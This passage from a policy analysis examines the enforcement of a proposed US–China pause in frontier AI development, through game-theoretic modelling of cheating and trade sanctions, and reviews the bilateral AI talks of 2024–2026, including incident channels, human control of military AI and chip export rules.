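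Gan invented the game's payoffs for illustration, and its risks are milder than those in the scenario behind his fuller model. He bases that scenario partly on the AI Futures Project's judgments and does not present it as an estimate. When he uses its 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather let the follower break out than restart its own development, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but by month 10.4 the leader has too little time to respond. Cooperation therefore works for only about four months in the middle of the pause. A danger that gives both countries a strong reason to stop can thus make the agreement harder to enforce.

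The game treats a follower as having won once it passes the frozen leader, but in Gan's fuller model the leader can still reach top-expert AI first. If the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits all 36 months, the leader gets there first, at month 39.6, because the follower progresses slowly once it has nobody left to copy. The clock therefore matters most if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for example because the follower could use it to launch a crippling cyberattack.

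### Threatening trade to get a deal

Gan also assumes that both countries want to sign. Simon Goldstein and Salib argued in October 2026 that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or limits on trade, to get a mutual deal.

The first half of this is persuasive, and it rules out the simplest design, a plain pause, which would keep China six or seven months behind for as long as it lasted. Plan A avoids that problem by sharing algorithms, and the MIRI treaty does so by setting a ceiling that both countries can reach. Under either one, the United States would give up part or all of its lead.

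Whether the threat of sanctions is bargaining or coercion depends on what China gets for giving in. If a deal leaves China better off than it is today, the threat only discourages it from holding out for more. If the deal leaves China worse off than it is today but better off than under sanctions, China has a reason to sign and then cheat.

Gan's numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose American sanctions cut the value of a race to China from 1.0 to 0.7, while cooperation is still worth 2.5. China then has more to lose if it is caught cheating, so the critical window falls to 5.9 months and cooperation lasts until about month 23 instead of month 18.9. If instead the balance of power gives the United States 60 per cent of the control over the future, both under the agreement and in a race, China gains less from cooperating, and Gan finds that the agreement lasts only until month 2.9.

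The threat of sanctions can also be too strong. If sanctions cut the value to China of a race below 0.6, China would do better not to restart its programme even if the United States cheated. The United States could then break out without fear of a response. China would foresee this and have little reason to sign.

The United States may not be able to make such a threat anyway. In Trump's 2025 trade war, China retaliated so effectively that he backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Bresnick (2026) likewise thinks that Chinese controls on rare earths, minerals that many electronics need, frightened Washington into a technological détente (*U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*). China controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's rare earth supply. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* adds that supply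 chains rerouted around many of the American tariffs.

Chip restrictions are a better instrument than tariffs because China still depends on American chips. But the United States already restricts them, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, so it can hardly use these existing measures as a threat. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls also strengthen China's drive to acquire AI capabilities by worsening the shortage that motivates it. If so, carrying out a threat to tighten controls would make a later agreement less likely.

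An offer to relax existing controls in return for a verified pause would be much closer to a bargain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes an American choice between enforcing technology controls and trading them away in a deal with China. If Washington trades them for calmer relations or larger purchases, it can no longer offer to relax them in return for a pause.

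Giving China chips in return for its cooperation has its own danger, because it brings China closer to the United States in compute. In Gan's model, cooperation ends at month 8 rather than month 18.9 when the follower does twice as much research of its own and copies less. The United States could reduce this danger by supplying chips only to monitored data centres, preferably outside China. Beijing would then have to accept the kind of tracking it rebuked Nvidia for.

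## The American–Chinese talks of 2024–2026

A verified pause would take far more cooperation than the United States and China have managed so far. Since 2024, their officials have held several talks on AI, and their presidents have discussed it at four meetings. The two governments have promised to keep humans in charge of some weapons and agreed to hold regular talks and warn each other of accidents. They have not agreed on any limit on how capable AI may become or how quickly companies may develop it.

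| Meeting | What came out of it | Kind of result | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 2024 | An exchange of views | Communication | There was nothing to check |
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans keep control of nuclear weapons | A limit on use | Not in practice |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A promise to hold government talks on AI | Communication | Yes, because the talks either happen or don't |
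| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Communication | It can test the channel, but cannot tell whether the other side reports everything |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions, by the American account | A limit on use | Neither government has said how |

### Geneva, and a promise about nuclear weapons

The idea of an emergency channel for AI goes back to a 2023 meeting at Woodside, near San Francisco, where Xi Jinping seemed to take it seriously. A large American delegation went to Geneva the next year with high hopes. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American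 proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

Biden and Xi reached an agreement in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, describes a narrower promise, that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain with humans. If an AI system read the radar data, reported an attack and recommended a response, leaving a president ten minutes to say yes or no, it would break the broader promise but not the narrower one.

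Neither country can verify either version, because that would require inspecting the software in the other's most secret military system. But they gave up very little by making the promise, since a government has no obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. Nixon could renounce biological weapons without inspectors for much the same reason. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on anything about AI.

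### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it did not seem very interested. That changed in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, officials quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel. A preview of the visit published by Fudan University in Shanghai, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the two sides had narrowed the agenda to three risks. One was unexpected failures or loss of control, which Chinese officials had dismissed as academic two years earlier.

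Four days after the summit ended, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In late July the ministry was still saying that China was willing to act on the leaders' consensus, as Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reports.

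Some Americans were wary of going further. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, wanted the administration to keep its expectations realistic. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and uses that to obtain concessions, as Washington now thinks happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. This makes the measured size of the American lead a bargaining issue, since China benefits in negotiations from appearing to be behind, even though looking capable helps its companies win customers.

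### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, prepared the September summit in New York. They discussed AI during consultations on trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Having the same people handle both subjects makes it easier to exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips can also hold up the talks on AI.

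After the summit, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The dialogue's next session was due by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but that the published terms do not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

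A warning can still be valuable if it comes early enough. Suppose AI agents from an American company break into a Chinese bank, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it was an accident. If Beijing discovers the break-in first, Washington will call it an accident whether or not it was one, so Beijing learns nothing from the call. But a deliberate attacker would rarely give itself away before its victim had noticed. If it did so only 5 per cent of the time, and a government always called at once after a real accident, an early call should raise Beijing's estimate to about 90 per cent.

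The channel therefore works best if both governments learn quickly of accidents inside their own companies, and neither can be sure of that today. They also need to know which accidents to report. The Indian Express's *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* suggests that common methods of testing models could help them decide. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released ten days before the summit, also supports sharing information about risks and cooperating on evaluation.

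American officials were wary of going beyond dialogue. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent said in November that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

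### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but his wording varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him speaking first of "any military decisions", then only of major actions and operations. Armies already use AI to pick out objects in drone footage and assess threats, so the broader commitment would change a great deal, while the narrower one would perhaps change nothing.

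Even the narrow version leaves a large gap. Bessent did not say whether a commander's approval of an operation would count as human involvement if 200 drones then each chose their own target.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the military agreement in a written statement. The agreement may be a real understanding between the presidents, but officials in either country would have trouble saying what it forbids.

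TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Compliance matters more for military AI than for nuclear weapons because the temptation to cheat is stronger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. An army that waits for a human may lose to one that doesn't, and each side knows that the other could remove the human by changing its software in the first hour of a war. Liao wants clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, because he thinks commanders under pressure will otherwise come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

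### What China wants

Chinese officials talk about human control more readily than American ones do. Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry set out the official position in full in August, in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026). He quoted Xi's demand that AI remain under human control "at all times" and noted reports that some models could attack critical infrastructure. He compared development and security to the two wings of a bird, and said China was speeding up its research on an AI law.

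But Sun did not ask anyone to slow down. He wanted AI in every part of the Chinese economy, with an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035, and he wanted other countries to keep their research and supply chains open. His main complaint was that a few countries and companies might monopolise AI. He wanted countries to make the rules mainly through the United Nations, with an equal say for each. For China, then, keeping AI under control concerns how people build and use it and who writes the rules, and does not require slower development.

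Chinese commentators read Amodei's pacing proposal as a way to keep China second. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that a leader struggling to keep its advantage will naturally want its rivals to slow down. A Global Times editorial objected especially to the order of Amodei's steps. As La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) summarises it, Amodei would first choke off China's development to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed talk of slowing down as fear-mongering.

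The complaint about the order is fair, because Amodei does want the democracies' lead to be as large as possible. That doesn't mean the dangers are invented, and Xi himself warns of some of them. The editorial also makes a better argument, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, that shutting China out would raise the "trial-and-error costs" of AI and the risk of losing control of it. If two countries hide their accidents from each other, each may repeat the other's. In Gan's model, sharing safety research sharply reduces the danger, which supports the editorial's argument.

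China has several reasons not to slow down:

- **It thinks it is close.** Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the best Chinese models only 2.7 per cent behind the best American ones. (A small difference in test scores can still take months to close.)
- **It expects to gain from using AI as well as from having the best model.** Scott Kennedy of CSIS says that the Chinese see several races where Americans see one, and that China concentrates on applying AI in manufacturing, robots and other industries. A pause in frontier training would interrupt a race that China may consider less important, but Beijing could fear that limits would spread to the others.
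- **Time may be on its side.** The Brussels Times carried an opinion article pointing out that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A slowdown now would impose a ceiling just as this advantage began to show.

The last reason is weaker than it looks. Remler says that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain that they have too little compute. Some have said they may never catch up. A country that is short of chips now but expects to have plenty later should welcome a pause, if it could keep building chip factories and power stations during it. The United States would then have good reason to insist that a pause also cover compute, the part China would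 find hardest to accept.

Americans also disagree about whether China is really uninterested in superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a suspicion in Washington that China's talk of applications hides a secret programme in the mountains. Most of the insiders the Los Angeles Times consulted believe that Beijing's guidance to its companies reflects its real aims. If they are right, China has little interest in racing to superintelligence but also little reason to make concessions for a treaty against it.

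Meanwhile, in July 2026, China founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which brings governments together around open-source models and the needs of poorer countries. Sun lists it among the public goods China provides to the world. The organisation gives China influence over rules and standards, and perhaps customers, but its purpose is to spread AI rather than to restrain it. There are signs of restraint elsewhere. The Indian Express reports that Chinese officials have discussed with companies whether to restrict foreign access to their most advanced models.

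### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule closing a gap in its export controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could rent them in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

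The rule could matter a good deal to Chinese laboratories. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. By contrast, Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence. China would therefore have little reason to make concessions in return for more H200s, but more reason to make them for restored access to rented chips.

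The rule did not stop the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but did not announce a starting date for tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods. The economist Alicia García-Herrero thinks Beijing attributed the new curbs to divisions inside the American administration and wanted to keep Trump on its side. She thinks China needed to stop the controls from multiplying and to hold off on new restrictions on rare earths, which would wreck the trade truce.

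Her reading supports those who think controls create leverage. If Xi went to such trouble to prevent further controls, relief must be worth something to him. Salib and Goldstein would use that dependence to obtain a deal on the pace of AI development. So far Washington has not asked for one. It tightened the rule without naming any limit on AI that China could accept in return for relief, so the rule works only as a punishment.

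Others think the controls destroy the trust an agreement would need. The controls dominated the discussion at Geneva. In the China Daily article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (2026), Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu compared the American order of June, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, to Cold War tactics. An article carried by Fudan University reports researchers' warning that splitting the world's AI community erodes the shared standards, benchmarks and evidence needed to govern AI safely. It also describes Chinese doctoral students who cannot get Western visas. Students like these might one day design inspections with Western researchers.

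Both sides can be right, because a control affects two things at once. Let *x* be what relief from the controls would be worth to China, *p* the chance, in China's eyes, that the United States would really grant the relief and keep its word, and *y* what China would give up by accepting a limit on AI. China should accept if

$$p\,x > y$$

Suppose a new rule raises *x* from 10 to 15. If *p* stays at 0.6, the value of the American offer rises from 6 to 9. But if China takes the rule as proof that Washington means to hold it down whatever China does, and *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.35, the value drops to 5.25. The rule improves the offer only if *p* stays above 0.4.

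American politics is probably lowering *p*. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, to press for stricter controls on advanced chips. Trump's promise of relief would then be worth less, since he might not be able to keep it. An offer that gave China something immediately in return for an early, visible step would depend less on his successors.

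China also has leverage. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The presidents expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The tariff cuts and the truce are likely to take up much of that meeting.

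### Pressure from other governments

Other countries would share the damage if the United States or China lost control of AI, but they have little say in the talks. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on 23 November for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight. China may welcome the idea because it wants the United Nations to lead on AI, although independent oversight could mean foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories. The United States will almost certainly reject it, since Trump has given speeches against global rules.

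European leaders have gone further than either power. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed pacing in September, and eight EU countries backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. The EU's AI Act already provides for model evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds. But, as The Brussels Times argues, Europe mostly regulates products it does not make.

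On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a milder French proposal, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. The companies' signatures may still be useful, because a government can warn a rival about an accident only if the company involved has reported it.

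Britain will try next, and wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The United States and China, both G20 members, have already accepted weak versions of human oversight and incident reporting between themselves. Independent checks would be new, and will probably be the hardest part to get them to accept.
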